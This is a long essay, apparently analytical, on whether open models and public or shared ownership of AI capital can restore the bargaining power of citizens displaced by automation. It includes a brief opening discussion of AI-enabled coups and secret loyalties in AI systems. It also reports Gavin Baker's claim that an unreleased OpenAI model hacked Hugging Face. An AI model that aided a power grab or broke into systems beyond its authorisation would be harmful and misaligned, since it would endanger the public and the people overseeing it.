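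Automating even part of an army would help the plotters, because fewer people would have to agree. They would not have to automate all of it, since in many past coups a small force took control of the capital while most of the military waited to see who would win. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 soldiers and fully trusts 100 of them. If a crackdown takes 500 soldiers, he must send at least 400 who might refuse, which is roughly the position in which the tsar lost Petrograd in 1917. If it takes 20 operators in a control room, he can pick them all from the 100 he trusts.

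Much of this is still conjecture. No one has carried out such a coup, and robots that can search houses, guard prisoners and run a city for months would have to be far more capable than the ones that carried ammunition in Ukraine. A ruler would also have to trust machines that someone else might have tampered with. Davidson and colleagues think the danger can be prevented, and recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors check for secret loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable systems. Their argument does not depend on mass unemployment. A country could lose the protection that reluctant soldiers provide while almost everyone still had a job.

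### Figures that would show a break

States still depend on their people's work for production. That dependence may be weakening for entry-level workers in some office jobs, and the next sign of trouble would be the same change among experienced workers. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, so the French figures are worth following. Several years of falling total employment while output rose would be stronger evidence that production depends less on workers. If average wages fell while output per hour kept growing, that would suggest that automation had gone past the point where it benefits workers. The most direct evidence would be a long, well-supported strike that barely reduced a major industry's output.

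Public revenue depends on work about as much as it has for decades. A reasonable warning sign would be taxes on pay falling below half of US federal revenue while total revenue held up. The federal government could then do without workers more easily than without machines. Norway's oil income shows that a democracy can survive a smaller shift away from taxes on pay.

Armies still depend on soldiers, and that dependence has recently grown a little. The number to watch is how many people it takes to keep a hundred drones or robots in action. A sign that the dependence had broken would be an army that grew stronger over several years while its personnel, including mechanics and suppliers, fell by half or more. No comparable public figure exists for control at home. Governments publish the size of their police forces, but this doesn't show how many officers a ruler would need to stop a general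 strike. The first clear evidence that rulers no longer depend on the police might be a crackdown that succeeded after most of the police had refused to take part.

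## What an open model adds to a citizen's bargaining position

Anyone who hopes that open models will replace the leverage people lose to automation has to explain why a ruler or employer would suffer if people who have those models refused to cooperate. Arming people with rifles gave them leverage because each rifle was useless without a person to fire it.

Anyone with enough chips can run as many copies of an open model as the chips will support, without depending on any particular person. If a million citizens download Kimi K3.1 Pro, none of them becomes harder to replace, because the owner of a data center can download the same file.

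Economists call two goods complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Rifles and recruits were complements, and so are open models and compute. A better open model makes everyone's chips more useful, so it helps people roughly in proportion to the chips they control. A company with a hundred thousand data-center chips therefore gains far more than someone with a laptop.

### The bargaining example with an open model

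In the last stage of the bargaining example, an owner and a workforce of citizens produced 100 a year together, but the owner's AI could produce 95 without them. The workforce got 2.5, and the owner would have lost 2.5 if the workforce had withdrawn its labor. Now suppose open models let the workforce produce 3 on its own. The two sides could produce 98 separately, so cooperation adds only 2. The workforce gets its own 3 plus half of that 2, or 4 in all. The owner gets 96 and could produce 95 alone, so it would now lose only 1 if the workforce withdrew.

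The citizens' income has risen by 60 percent, and the loss they can impose has fallen by 60 percent. More generally, let J be what the two sides produce together, A what the owner can produce alone, and B what the citizens can produce alone. The citizens get (J − A + B)/2, and the owner loses (J − A − B)/2 if they withdraw. Each extra unit that citizens can produce alone therefore raises their income and reduces the owner's loss by half a unit each.

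| Citizens' output alone | Citizens get | Owner gets | Cost of withdrawal to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 95 | 0 |

An open model gives citizens more bargaining power in the usual sense, because a better outside option lets them refuse a bad offer more easily, and the owner has to give up 1.5 to keep them. But the model only raises the least they would accept, from 0 to 3. The most the owner will pay for their cooperation is still 5. Most of their new income is protection, which they would keep if the owner walked away.

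The example holds joint output at 100, which may understate how much open models help citizens. Suppose citizens who use them also do their jobs better, so the two sides together produce 104. If the owner could still make only 95 alone, the citizens would get 6 and the owner would lose 3 if they withdrew, more than before they had the model. But the owner can run the same model without them. If that raises what the owner can make alone from 95 to 99, the citizens get 4 again and the owner again loses only 1 if they withdraw. So open models add leverage only if citizens do something with them that the owner can't copy.

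Citizens also have to be able to count on the 3 they make alone. If they buy their chips, electricity or hosting from the owner, it can threaten to cut them off. If a cutoff would reduce what they make alone from 3 to 1, the threat lowers their income from 4 to 3.

Competition between owners would help citizens more. If two owners could each make 95 alone and 100 with the citizens' help, they would bid against each other until the citizens received nearly all of the 5 that their work adds. The winning owner would then lose almost nothing if the citizens left, so the citizens would have a better income but hardly any leverage.

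The numbers change much more if citizens hold something the owner needs. Suppose a data center needs a permit that only the citizens can grant, and the owner could make just 60 without their agreement. Without an open model, the citizens would get 20, and the owner would lose 20 if they refused. With an open model, they get 21.5, and the owner would lose 18.5 if they refused. The permit accounts for nearly all of their income, and the model adds 1.5.

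Local consent to data centers may already give citizens some leverage. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* reports that investors in AI worry about opposition to data centers around the United States. Scarce data may be another source of leverage. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A company that wanted to sell a Māori speech model might have to bargain for those recordings. But the language has almost no commercial market, so a large company would lose little if the communities refused.

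### The cost of running an open model

AI developers rely on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves with the resources used to build it. A company with more compute can therefore train a better model. It can also run more copies of any model it has. Open release reduces the difference in quality within months, but not the difference in the number of copies.

The best open models are fairly close in quality to the best closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models in early December. Mozilla estimated that the lag is usually about 4.4 months. It used data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can finish half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. By this estimate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can, such as twelve hours compared with about seven.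 Mozilla also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the lag could shrink further. Even if it disappeared, the citizen and the owner would have the same model, but the owner would still have far more chips.

Almost no household can run a leading open model at home. AMD's setup for Kimi K3 used eight data-center chips, each of which needed at least 195 gigabytes of memory to hold the model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro should need similar hardware. Servers of this kind sell for several hundred thousand dollars. Renting the chips at an assumed $4 an hour each would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year if they ran continuously. They would draw perhaps 12 kilowatts, about as much as ten average American homes.

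People with less money can run smaller models. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top model on an index of general ability, presumably because many servers have less memory than the one AMD used. The best model for a single chip scored 23 points below.

A large company also gets more work out of each chip. Kimi K3 divides its parameters among 896 "experts" and uses only 16 of them for each token, or fragment of a word, according to the technology blogger Deepak Gupta. This keeps the calculation for each token small, but the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them available whether it serves one person or several hundred. A company can spread the cost of doing this across many customers. It can also process many requests together, so that each time a chip reads some parameters from memory, it uses them for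 many tokens rather than the single token that a person running one request at a time would get.

Suppose a home machine costing a few thousand dollars generates 50 tokens a second with a small open model, and a modest office task, such as researching and drafting a memo, takes 50,000 tokens. Running day and night, the machine would finish about 86 tasks a day.

The largest AI supercomputer in a 2025 Epoch AI survey was xAI's Colossus, which had about 200,000 chips. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, Colossus can complete about 346 million tasks a day, four million times as many as a household running one job at a time. That speed is plausible, since DeepSeek reported about 1,850 tokens a second per chip in early 2025, though for a smaller model. A household running ten jobs at once might complete ten times as many tasks, but Colossus would still do the work of 400,000 such households,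 and it would use a more capable model.

If each of America's roughly 130 million households bought such a machine and left it running one job at a time, together they would match about thirty data centers the size of Colossus. But the households would have to agree on what to do with the machines, and few of them own one.

Companies hold most large-scale compute. In the same survey of about 500 AI supercomputers, they owned 80 percent of the computing power, up from 40 percent in 2019. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15 percent in China. These shares are approximate, because the survey covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and they are more than a year old.

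Many advocates of openness accept that compute is concentrated. Konwinski (2026) argues for open science on democratic grounds in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, but he also writes that frontier-scale compute is increasingly scarce and that the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs can barely get any. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen are more hopeful in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), published by the Decentralization Research Center. After 36 interviews, they concluded that only chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, and that everywhere else there are working alternatives that don't depend on matching the frontier. Their findings are good evidence that people can build useful things without a frontier laboratory, but don't show that the alternatives are large enough to give anyone bargaining power.

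### Who gets the use and the revenue

Closed models still earn nearly all the revenue in the available figures. Mozilla announced at the launch of its first report in July 2026 that open models powered roughly a third of real-world AI use but captured only 4 percent of the revenue. According to Business Standard (2026), the revenue figure came from only one platform between May and September 2025, where open models handled about a fifth of the activity. Closed models therefore had about 80 percent of the use there and 96 percent of the revenue, so customers paid roughly six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones (96/80 compared with 4/20).

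Use has since moved toward open models in at least one market. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, had open weights. These rankings leave out the many people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they don't show who has most of the overall market.

Most of this use is also weak evidence about who controls the hardware. OpenRouter passes requests to companies that host the models, so a developer who switches from Claude to Kimi there still depends on someone else's chips. She does benefit from being able to change hosts easily. In the survey for Mozilla's report, 27 percent of developers named high infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other challenge.

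### Amodei's argument with Baker, Sacks and LeCun

In August 2026, a quarrel about Anthropic turned into a public debate over whether open models spread power. Gavin Baker, who runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, said on the podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker said he wouldn't bet on it. Kahn reported that Anthropic called the story "complete and utter nonsense."

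*达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Baker accepted a correction from an Anthropic researcher but kept to his larger point. He argued that if AI is dangerous, people can either let regulation concentrate it in the hands of a few chosen companies and politicians or distribute it widely. He wanted as many AI systems as possible, partly because one of them would then be more likely to share his values, and he hoped they would keep one another in check. He also mentioned that an unreleased OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July, and said the only remedy had been an open model.

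In *taxi driver*, the newsletter mtslive argued that this choice is too stark, citing guns as an example. It noted that the United States treats firearms as too dangerous either to centralize or to distribute, and has many policies between those extremes.

Amodei answered on X on August 15 and also rejected the choice. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power because of the scaling laws, regardless of regulation. Open weights help somewhat, he wrote, but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution" because they shift the concentration toward those with the most compute and chips, which he took to be roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware providers. He wanted rules that would constrain the frontier companies, leave room for open models and address the particular risks of both. He also thought that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people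 better than mobs do.

TechFeed reported that David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser who co-hosts *All-In*, posted nine replies. He relied on the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit while the public, whose interests are spread thinly, remains unorganized. Sacks thought a federal agency for testing models, "a DMV for AI," would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Much as Baker had, he described the disagreement as being over whether frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, as Amodei thought, or too powerful to centralize, as Sacks and his allies thought.

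Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI to the printing press and the internet. He argued that AI amplifies human intelligence by improving access to knowledge, and that a society needs AI systems with diverse values for the same reason it needs diverse media.

None of these replies shows that compute is less concentrated than Amodei said. Sacks may be right that testing requirements would favor large companies, but open models could still leave power with whoever owns the chips. The many systems Baker describes would check one another less well if most of them ran in the data centers of a few companies, which can turn them off or run more systems of their own.

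LeCun's comparison to the printing press is probably the most useful, because presses were expensive and still changed what people who didn't own one could do. Someone who learned from a pamphlet kept that knowledge and could use it to organize. As long as employers still need workers, an open model that helps workers organize could give them leverage. But the press had this effect in societies that depended on readers' work and taxes, so it doesn't show what happens when that dependence ends.

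### Money on both sides

Amodei has a commercial interest in this dispute because Anthropic sells access to closed models. In August its annualized revenue was $65 billion, and it was preparing to go public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the July letter defending open weights to the debut of Kimi K3, which approached the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. A free rival of that quality threatens Anthropic's prices. The makers of such rivals would bear part of the burden of some of the measures Amodei supports, such as chip controls and testing for near-frontier open models.

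He replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from employees of frontier AI companies, which Willison described as a request for international tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Amodei's preferred version would slow only the very best models and let others, including open ones, catch up. These are fair points, though a company can favor a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts its competitors more.

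Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, noted that Amodei had also recently toned down his warning about white-collar jobs and begun to call AI a multiplier of output. Ma noted a similar change in Sam Altman's tone as Anthropic and OpenAI both moved toward going public.

His critics have interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang promoted the July letter, sells the chips that run free models, so it gains when companies spend less on model access and more on chips. It would also lose sales under the chip controls that Amodei wants. Baker is a technology investor who put money into SpaceX early, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs a competitor of Anthropic. Sacks is a venture capitalist. LeCun led AI research at Meta while it was giving away the Llama models, and has since founded his own AI company. The figures on chips and ownership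 support the claim about compute, so accepting it doesn't require trusting any of these critics.

### Monopoly prices and the price of labor

Open models also limit what closed companies can charge, which is the strongest reply to Amodei. If several companies can host the same free model, none can charge much more than it costs to run. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, whose work MIT Sloan describes, argue that open models make AI available "at only the cost of compute power" and create competition like that in commodity markets. Amodei accepts part of this, writing in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that open models without dangerous capabilities cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them.

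A closed company competing with an open model can charge no more than the cost of running that model plus whatever its own model's lead is worth to the customer. Suppose a job is worth $50 to a customer. An open model can do it for $10, and a closed one makes fewer mistakes, which saves her $4. The closed company can charge at most $14. Without an open competitor, it might charge nearly $50.

Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a sixtieth of its earlier level over the 45 months to 2026, though better chips and software must account for part of the drop. In September the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on the general index and cost 60 percent as much. The direct saving from open models looks smaller. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* estimated that customers would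 have to spend between $350 million and $1.23 billion more if open models disappeared, which is at most about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026. The estimate may leave out discounts that closed companies offer because they fear open competitors.

The limit that open models put on prices is also loose, since customers pay several times as much for closed models. It moves with the cost of compute. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first rise in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. Other companies can host DeepSeek's weights and undercut it, but if chips become more expensive, every open model will too.

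Open models limit a seller's power over its customers. A company with a monopoly on capable AI could set any price, impose any terms and refuse service to anyone. The June 2026 restrictions made that danger clear. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI that month, argued that the US government and Anthropic had both shown that they could control access to AI, and that businesses and countries were hurrying to secure alternatives. The British government began to study what losing American frontier models would cost its economy. A country or company with a good open model can survive being cut off, so a threat to cut it off is less effective. This is a substantial check on power, and Amodei understates it when he says that open weights merely shift the concentration.

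Cheap AI can, however, increase an employer's power over workers. Suppose that an AI system can do a clerk's whole job and that a monopolist charges $40,000 a year for it. The employer has no reason to replace a clerk who accepts slightly less than that. If competition from open models brings the price down to $15,000, the clerk can ask for no more than $15,000. In the bargaining example, cheaper AI raises the output that the owner has left without workers after paying for AI.

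The citizen may not be poorer, since cheap AI would also make many of the things she buys cheaper. She might even prefer the open model to a single company that decides who may use AI. But her employer now has less reason to fear a strike, and most of the money it spends on AI goes to the owners of chips and data centers. Competition between models cannot redirect that money to her, though public or shared ownership of compute might.

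## Whether owning AI capital can replace labor as a source of power

If income moves from workers to the owners of chips, data centers and AI companies, one remedy is to make everyone an owner. A citizen with a share of that income could live without a wage. Ownership might also give her some of the leverage she loses when employers stop needing her, depending on what she owns and what she can do with it.

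AI capital can reach people as a cash dividend, as a financial claim such as shares or a stake in a fund, or as compute that they control through a household, a cooperative or a public body. The table compares these forms on the same four questions, with shares and fund stakes in separate rows because their answers differ.

| What people have | Can they withhold it? | Can the state seize or dilute it? | Who votes? | Can they sell it away? |
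|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | No | Yes, in any budget | Nobody, since there are no shares | No |
| Shares in their own name | Only by selling, and the machines keep running | Yes, but this would alarm other investors | The holder or a fund manager | Yes |
| Stake in a national fund | No | Yes, by changing the law | Officials | Usually not |
| Compute they control | Yes, by switching it off | Yes, by taking the machines | The household, or the members or officials in charge | Yes, unless a cooperative's or public body's rules forbid it |

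### Property that rulers had to bargain for

The best historical case that ownership can bring political power comes from taxation. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985) that European kings gave more say over policy to people whose wealth could move. A king could tax land without its owner's approval because land can't be moved. Merchants could hide their goods or ship them elsewhere, so he did better by offering them influence in return for their consent.

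Suppose merchants hold goods worth 100. If the king demands 30 percent without their consent, they move half the goods out of the country and he collects 15. If he gives them a veto over his wars, and they agree to stay and pay 25 percent, he collects 25. A king who needs money may well accept the veto to get the extra 10.

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argued that newly rich people outside the ruling elite press for representative government because they fear that an autocrat will take what they own. In data going back to the nineteenth century, they found that democratization was more likely where incomes were unequal, which often meant that a new commercial class was getting rich. It was less likely where a few families held the land. On this view, giving every citizen some AI capital would create an enormous group with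 property to defend.

But small shareholders would lack the merchants' main advantage. A merchant who left England could take his wool with him, whereas if a citizen sells her shares in a data center company, the data center stays where it is and keeps running, and the company keeps paying tax.

AI capital may become more mobile. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that owners could build robot factories almost anywhere once they no longer needed skilled workers nearby. They could put new investment in a country with lower taxes without shipping old machines there. If two countries start with equal amounts of capital and it earns 5 percent a year, sending all new investment to one of them would give it twice as much as the other in around a decade. At 100 percent, it would take less than a year. But executives and large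 investors decide where to build, so they would get the merchants' kind of power. Small holders would get it only if they controlled those decisions.

The founders of AI companies also fit Ansell and Samuels's description better than a household with a few thousand dollars in shares does. New property owners have often sought rights only for people like themselves. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class householders but not to most workers.

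A ruler who seizes a data center also does not have to worry about withheld effort, as rulers did with conscripts, because the chips run as fast for him as they did for their owners. He may need some technicians, but he can ignore the millions of people who used to hold shares.

Rulers often leave property alone because they want more investment. A government that takes one company's shares may find that nobody will finance the next data center. Citizens who held the same shares as banks and billionaires would get some of this protection, because a government could hardly seize their shares without alarming the other investors. This is probably the best argument for giving people ordinary shares instead of a special public stake, but the protection lasts only while the government needs private investors.

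### Taxes, accounts and funds

The simplest proposals would tax AI and pay out the money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favor a token tax like the one Amodei suggested, with cloud companies checking how much usage each AI company sells. The tax would apply only to final users, not to businesses that build AI into products for other businesses. Each country would tax the AI its own people use, wherever the servers are.

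Such a tax would raise little now. Amodei's suggested rate of 3 percent would have brought in about $2 billion a year from Anthropic at its August 2026 revenue, less than $6 for each American. For the tax to raise $1,000 a year for each American at that rate, AI companies would have to sell more than $11 trillion of AI a year.

A token tax also misses people who run open models on their own chips, because they don't buy tokens. Irwin and colleagues list this as a problem for further research. The exemption would help a household with one machine, but it would help a company with its own data center far more. Irwin and colleagues also fear that AI could create new rentier states, and their own tax might do the same if it became a main source of revenue. They propose passing such laws early, before governments lose interest.

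Universal basic capital would give people assets instead of payments. A 2025 American law already does this on a small scale, providing $1,000 in stock index funds for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. If the money grows by 7 percent a year, each child will have about $3,400 at 18. Amodei has mentioned "universal capital accounts" as one way to support people if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that wealth will mostly go to people who own the robots, so more people should own them.

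OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5 percent of itself for such a fund. The stake was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026) and would be worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). The higher figure is about $184 for each American, or $9 a year if the fund paid out 5 percent annually.

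OpenAI would donate the shares and hoped other AI companies would do the same. Neither OpenAI nor the White House had confirmed the specific terms when the report appeared. It was unclear who would vote the shares and whether Congress would have to approve the fund. President Trump had said in June that the public could become a partner of the companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the returns might pay for a dividend to households.

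Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take ten times as much, and to make the transfer mandatory. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and hand them over. The tax would apply to every class of share, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes.

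The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would vote the public's shares and choose representatives on each company's board. Those directors would have to promote aims such as worker welfare and public safety even at the expense of profit. Sanders's bill had little chance in the Republican Congress, but the idea was popular. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69 percent supported forcing AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund.

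Critics worry about how owning a stake in AI companies would affect the government. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who argues that a government cannot be neutral toward companies it partly owns when it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. Even a small stake could affect its judgment. Axios calculated in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. According to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, David Sacks fears that public ownership would merge the government with the AI companies and lead to mass surveillance.

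Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that such critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Unlike an ordinary customer, a public owner could question executives and refuse their plans. Whether that helps citizens depends on whom the public owner answers to.

In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue for more than redistribution. They accept that AI could make people comfortable, but they distrust "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power." They want a high standard of living for everyone and no monopoly on the most capable AI. They also want people to be able to create economic value and displace existing elites long after AI can do most work. They propose developing technology that keeps people economically relevant. If that succeeded, it would preserve some of the need for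 people, which a dividend does not.

### One family under the Sanders fund

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, puts the fund's initial value at about $7 trillion. That is about $20,600 for each of 340 million Americans, or $82,000 for a couple with two children. A 5 percent payout would bring this family about $4,100 a year if the government paid all of it in cash, though the bill also lets it spend the money on things like health care and housing. The median American household income was about $83,700 in 2024. If the parents lost jobs that paid this much, the fund would have to be about twenty times as large to replace their income at the same payout rate.

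Even $4,100 may be too high. The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, although he admits that many AI firms are not profitable. Because the fund would own only half of each company, it could collect $350 billion only if the companies paid all their shareholders $700 billion, which is more than the roughly $630 billion that S&P 500 companies paid in 2024. If AI companies paid out 1 percent of their value, which is more than many large technology companies do, the family would get about $820.

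The family would own one 170-millionth of each company. An investor who had owned 10 percent of a company before the tax would still own 5 percent, the same as 8.5 million such families combined. The investor could vote those shares directly, while the family would have to rely on the commissioners.

The parents, as citizens, would have some influence over the commissioners. They cast two of about 155 million votes for president in 2024, or one in 78 million. That is more than twice their share of each company, so letting families vote their own part of the fund would not necessarily give them more power than an ordinary election does.

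With half the votes, the commission could block almost any proposal at a shareholders' meeting, and it might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or firing large numbers of people. This would give citizens some protection from AI companies, but much less from a president who wanted those companies to supply automated police, because the president would nominate the commissioners who vote the shares. Up to four of the seven commissioners could belong to the same party, which would give that party a majority.

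### Alaska's dividend

Alaska, which Sanders cites as a model, shows that a governor can cut a public dividend. The state has saved part of its oil income in the Permanent Fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In an advisory vote in 1999, 83 percent of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But in 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

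State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law entitled residents to the full dividend. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but the court held that the legislature must appropriate the dividend every year and that the governor may veto it.

Alaskans had nothing to withhold, so they had to respond as voters. Walker ended his campaign for reelection in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger dividends. Legislators still did not restore the old formula. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, when the fund held over $89 billion. Five percent of that is nearly $4.5 billion, while a $1,000 dividend for roughly 600,000 people costs $0.6 billion. The state spends most of what it takes from the fund on public services, which also benefit residents, and Walker did face a budget crisis. But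 if a state can halve a popular payment that people have received for over thirty years, an AI dividend would be no safer. Roll Call describes the payout in Sanders's bill as an annual appropriation as well.

### How shares become concentrated

A government cannot use a budget to cut off ordinary shares, but their owners can sell them. From October 1992, Russia offered almost all of its 148 million people a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. They could exchange it for shares in state companies, give it to an investment fund or sell it. Consumer prices rose roughly 25-fold that year, and many people whose savings had become worthless sold their vouchers quickly. Vouchers often traded for the equivalent of $5 to $20. At $20 each, all of them together were worth only about $3 billion, although they were claims on a large part of Russian industry.

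By mid-1994, about 40 million Russians owned shares on paper, but control mostly went to managers, partly because the rules let employees and managers buy 51 percent of their own company on easy terms. Some of the funds that collected vouchers disappeared. In a separate program in 1995, a few bankers lent the government money against shares in its most valuable companies and ended up owning them.

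Even owners on that scale were not safe. In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man and a donor to opposition parties. The following year it took over the main part of his oil company, Yukos. He had much more property to defend than any household with an AI stake would, and he had tried to use it politically, as Ansell and Samuels would expect, but the government controlled the police and the courts.

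Russia's inflation and weak courts make it an extreme case, and AI shares would get fairer prices on an established stock exchange. But Czechoslovakia, which had much lower inflation, also gave out vouchers, and people there placed about 70 percent of their voucher points with investment funds. Many probably did not want to study hundreds of companies. Using a fund is a reasonable choice for one family, but it leaves the votes with fund managers.

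Trammell and Patel think AI could concentrate ownership even without panic or fraud. In the past, owners who accumulated more machines also made workers more valuable, which raised wages and limited inequality. If machines could replace workers completely, owners could keep accumulating them without wages catching up. People who saved more or earned better returns would keep growing richer relative to everyone else.

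Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly homes, which are of little use for running robots or data centers. Trammell and Patel suggest that if all income came from capital, the income Gini might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

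Distributing shares equally would delay the concentration of capital but might not prevent it. Suppose everyone starts with $20,000 and earns 8 percent a year. After thirty years, a family that spends its returns still has $20,000, while an investor who has other income and reinvests the returns has about $200,000. The best investments may also be closed to small savers. Private companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

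These forecasts depend on AI replacing nearly all labor. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates the claim that labor's share of income will fall to zero from the claim that, if it does, only a worldwide progressive tax on capital can prevent extreme inequality. Labor still receives more than half of income in the United States, so its share is far from zero. If it did fall that far, owners could avoid a national tax by moving their capital abroad, the same mobility that gave merchants their power.

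Trammell and Patel would tax large fortunes and inheritances heavily and redistribute the capital itself, since sharing only its income would leave power with whoever controlled the machines. They also consider limiting how fast people may spend their assets, so that nobody becomes destitute by selling everything. A ban on sales, like the one in Sanders's bill, would go further and stop richer people from buying the public's shares, but it would also prevent the public from using the threat of selling as leverage.

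### Votes that savers do not cast

Many workers already own capital through their pensions. In *The Unseen Revolution* (1976), the management writer Peter Drucker estimated that American pension funds held at least a quarter of the shares in the country's companies. He wrote that if socialism meant workers owning the means of production, the United States was the first truly socialist country. But this ownership did not make workers more powerful. Union membership fell from about a fifth of employees in 1983 to about a tenth now, and labor's share of income has also fallen. Pension funds may not have caused these declines, but they did not give workers a way to stop them.

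Savers seldom control the votes attached to their shares. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, has over two million members and about $500 billion. Even at CalPERS, which is more democratic than most funds, members elect only six of the 13 board members. Trustees of private pension funds must by law act solely for the sake of members' benefits, so they cannot freely use their votes to save members' jobs. Many other savers use index funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest managers of such funds cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies.

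Shareholder votes can change a company. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil and won three seats on the oil company's board because much larger funds supported it. The managers of those funds decided the contest, and most of the people whose savings they managed had no vote in it.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants equaled about 0.025 percent of the value of those interests, although the restructuring that set the foundation's stake had happened only in October. The foundation owns about 26 percent of the company but legally controls it. If OpenAI gives the government 5 percent, control will therefore depend more on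 the terms attached to the shares than on the percentage, and a fund could hold $62.5 billion in OpenAI shares without any say in what the company builds.

### Compute that people control

Withholding compute would resemble a labor strike more than withholding any other form of AI capital would. Suppose a country produced 100 units of output, 40 from machines owned by cooperatives and 60 from machines owned by private companies, and neither group needed the other. If the government took a fifth of everything, the cooperatives could cut its revenue from 20 units to 12 by switching off their machines. They would have hardly any leverage over the companies, which would still produce 60 units, but they could live on what their own machines produced.

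No current proposal comes near that scale. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested universal basic compute, under which everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. Recipients would still depend on the company running the data center, which could cut them off. Public bodies can own the machines instead. Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, an open model published in 2025, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster. Such projects could protect researchers and small businesses from a company that refuses to serve them, but not from the government, which can decide who uses the machines.

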